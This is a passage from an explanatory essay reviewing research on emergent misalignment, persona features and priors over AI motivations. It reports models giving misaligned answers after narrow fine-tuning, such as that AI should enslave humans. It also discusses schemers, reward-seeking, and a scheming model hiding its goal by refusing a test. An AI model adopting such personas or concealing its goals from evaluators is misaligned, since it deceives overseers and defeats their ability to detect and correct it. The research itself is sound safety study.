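The formula has a more serious limitation for questions about goals. J averages the reward and the penalty over the prompts used in training, so what the model does on any other prompt doesn't affect J. The formula therefore can't predict behaviour in a deployment situation that training left out. That behaviour depends on how the network's weights connect one prompt to another, so the choice of coordinates matters again.

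For example, suppose a model's misbehaviour in each domain is g + s, where g is a trait shared by all domains and s is a habit specific to that domain. Both g and every s start at zero, and fine-tuning raises misbehaviour to 1 in a single domain. Gradient descent changes g and that domain's s equally, so both end at 0.5, and misbehaviour in every other domain rises to 0.5. But if the network stores the shared trait as a weight u, training ends with g = 0.9 when g = 3u and with g = 0.1 when g = u/3.

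All three networks behave identically before fine-tuning, and identically in the training domain afterwards. They differ only in how sensitive the shared trait is to a change in the weights. Pretraining could affect that sensitivity without affecting any of the model's initial outputs, so we can't determine which network we have from a prior over outputs alone.

### How far narrow training spreads

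Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas, show which kind of solution real models tend to find. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. On a set of questions unrelated to coding, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

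A model that wrote insecure code and otherwise stayed the same could also have fitted the training data, so something other than the data must favour the broader misalignment. Training on the same code didn't cause similar misalignment when the users in the examples explicitly asked for insecure code. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained before the insecure-code training, so the effect doesn't require earlier safety training.

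The most direct evidence on why training reaches the broad solution comes from Soligo and colleagues (2026). According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), general misalignment is much easier to reach than narrow misalignment by measures of efficiency and stability. Turner and colleagues (2025) show how small the necessary change can be. They tried fine-tuning as limited as a rank-one change to one weight matrix, and got 40% misaligned answers from a model with 14 billion parameters while 99% of its answers stayed coherent.

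Measures of this kind usually depend on coordinates. A natural measure of efficiency is how much a solution reduces the loss for a given size of weight change, and a natural measure of stability is how little the loss rises when the weights are noisy. In the example above, a purely general solution has to raise g by 1, which means changing u by 1/3 if g = 3u, but by 3 if g = u/3. The purely narrow solution changes s by 1 in both networks, so the general solution is the smaller change in the first network and the larger one in the second.

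LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, adds another ambiguity because it writes the change to a weight matrix as a product of two smaller matrices. As with the weights in f(x) = abx, multiplying one factor by ten and dividing the other by ten leaves the product unchanged but changes the factors' sizes and their sensitivity to noise. Measuring the product avoids this ambiguity but still depends on the scale of the original weights.

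These measures can still help predict what fine-tuning will do, since fine-tuning uses the same coordinates. They don't show that general misalignment is simpler in any sense that would carry over to a network with a different design.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice using different learning rate schedules, looking for a run with a training loss as low as the others but noticeably better alignment. They didn't find one. This is fairly weak evidence, since they didn't penalize broad misbehaviour directly and used only one model and dataset for this test. They also compared the harmlessness of each model's answers to individual questions with the pretrained model's scores on the same questions. The average correlation was about 0.3 on the larger question sets, so the pretrained scores account for roughly 9% of the variation.

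### Where the shared trait comes from

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for the shared trait in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 2.1 million features, the one that most strongly controlled misalignment was what they call a "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better.

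In their explanation, pretraining teaches a model many characters, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, because this reduces the training loss, and the model also picks up the rest of those characters' behaviour. In the toy model, such a character would be a shared trait that a small change in the weights can greatly increase.

OpenAI's o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward it for inaccurate answers. A reward is only one number, so they infer that this sort of misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training, whereas safety training made no clear difference when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on written examples. We would roughly expect this from the reweighting formula, because reinforcement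 learning amplifies outputs the model already produces, while written examples supply the outputs themselves.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four open-weight models to text. They searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection, and those most closely linked to the features were often stories of villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that the prior for fine-tuning reflects what people have written, at least for this sort of misbehaviour.

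Some aspects of the effect are more robust than others. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but this was mostly due to differences in response length. With lengths equalized, models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates change substantially with the choice of judge or threshold, and that it is still unknown why narrow training generalizes so broadly.

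These studies mostly measure models' answers rather than their goals. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), for instance, reports misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports advice. A model could produce an answer praising AI domination without being disposed to pursue it. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not goal-directed. This behaviour is therefore evidence about which traits training spreads, and only indirectly about scheming.

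### Priors over characters

Marks and colleagues generalize from these findings, arguing that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict how training on an example will generalize, we should ask what sort of character would give that response. A strict version of this view treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating about which character is speaking.

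Suppose the Assistant is a helpful character with probability 99% and a malicious one with probability 1%. When nobody has asked for insecure code, the helpful character writes it 2% of the time and the malicious one 60%. Each example of insecure code then multiplies the odds of malice by 30, so the probability of the malicious character rises to 23% after one example and 90% after two. If the user asks for insecure code and both characters would comply equally often, the probability stays at 1%. This matches the finding that an explicit request prevents broad misalignment.

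Taken literally, though, the calculation would make the malicious character practically certain after 6,000 examples, but GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time. Other characters, such as a careless programmer, might explain the data better, or fine-tuning might shift the probabilities much less than Bayes' theorem implies. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong, but they still expect training to reuse existing characters where it can, much as evolution adapted one forelimb structure for different animals.

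One of their own experiments shows that later training affects more than the Assistant's lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model continued the message with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other outcome 1% of the time. The pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

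A prior over characters could also miss goals that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to answer questions knowledgeably but deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate someone who knows about them and lies, or it could switch, for those questions only, to simulating someone whose knowledge stops in 2020. The outputs are the same, but the second model conceals information without simulating a liar. They suggest that much more reinforcement learning could give a model goals that belong to no character, though they didn't notice their account becoming less useful as such training grew in 2025.

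*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* found that training on number sequences from a misaligned model could cause misalignment even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The remaining numbers have no obvious connection to the character of whoever wrote them, so not all of this generalization seems to depend on a character's recognizable traits.

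*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues more broadly that most methods for studying personas can't separate competing hypotheses about a model's motivation, because they describe behaviour on familiar inputs or explore it informally. A model might do better on alignment tests while its underlying motivation stays the same.

### Priors over motivations

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from late 2025, puts the prior directly on motivations. A motivation's final probability depends on its prior and on its fitness, which is how much training strengthens it because of the behaviour it causes. In the essay's simple model of training, three kinds of motivation can reach maximum fitness: a desire for reward or something close to it, a schemer's motivations, and a patchwork of narrower motivations that together produce highly rewarded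 behaviour. The motivation developers intended can have lower fitness if the rewards are flawed.

Several motivations can be equally fit, in which case the prior determines which one the model learns. The familiar considerations the essay lists conflict, since counting favours schemers over reward-seekers and speed favours reward-seekers. Pretraining also matters, and the essay notes that current models often finish training without discovering cheats that would have earned more reward.

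According to the essay, enough selection overwhelms the pretrained prior. If we apply the reweighting formula to motivations by analogy, this is true only when their rewards differ. Suppose pretraining makes the intended motivation 1,000 times as probable as reward-seeking, but reward-seeking earns 10β more reward. The difference multiplies the odds in favor of reward-seeking by e^10, or about 22,000, so reward-seeking becomes about 22 times as probable as the intended motivation. But if a schemer and a reward-seeker earn exactly the same reward, the odds between them stay at their pretrained value, however small β is.

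One commenter objected that counting arguments are valid only if they are grounded in the prior of neural networks. For a model that starts from pretrained weights, this would mean showing that those weights make scheming goals easy to reach. The essay acknowledges that its method won't help much if each step of training depends heavily on the motivations the model already has. For example, early punishment might stop a model from ever trying a cheat that would have been rewarded later. A 2026 follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the method also leaves out the possibility that an AI might change its motivations by reflecting on them.

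The essay proposes a way to separate some motivations that look alike in training. Developers could credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward should accept, even if it expects developers to train the tendency away afterwards. A model that wants influence after deployment should refuse, to keep its goal hidden. An honest model should also refuse, so this test can't distinguish it from a model that is hiding its goal.
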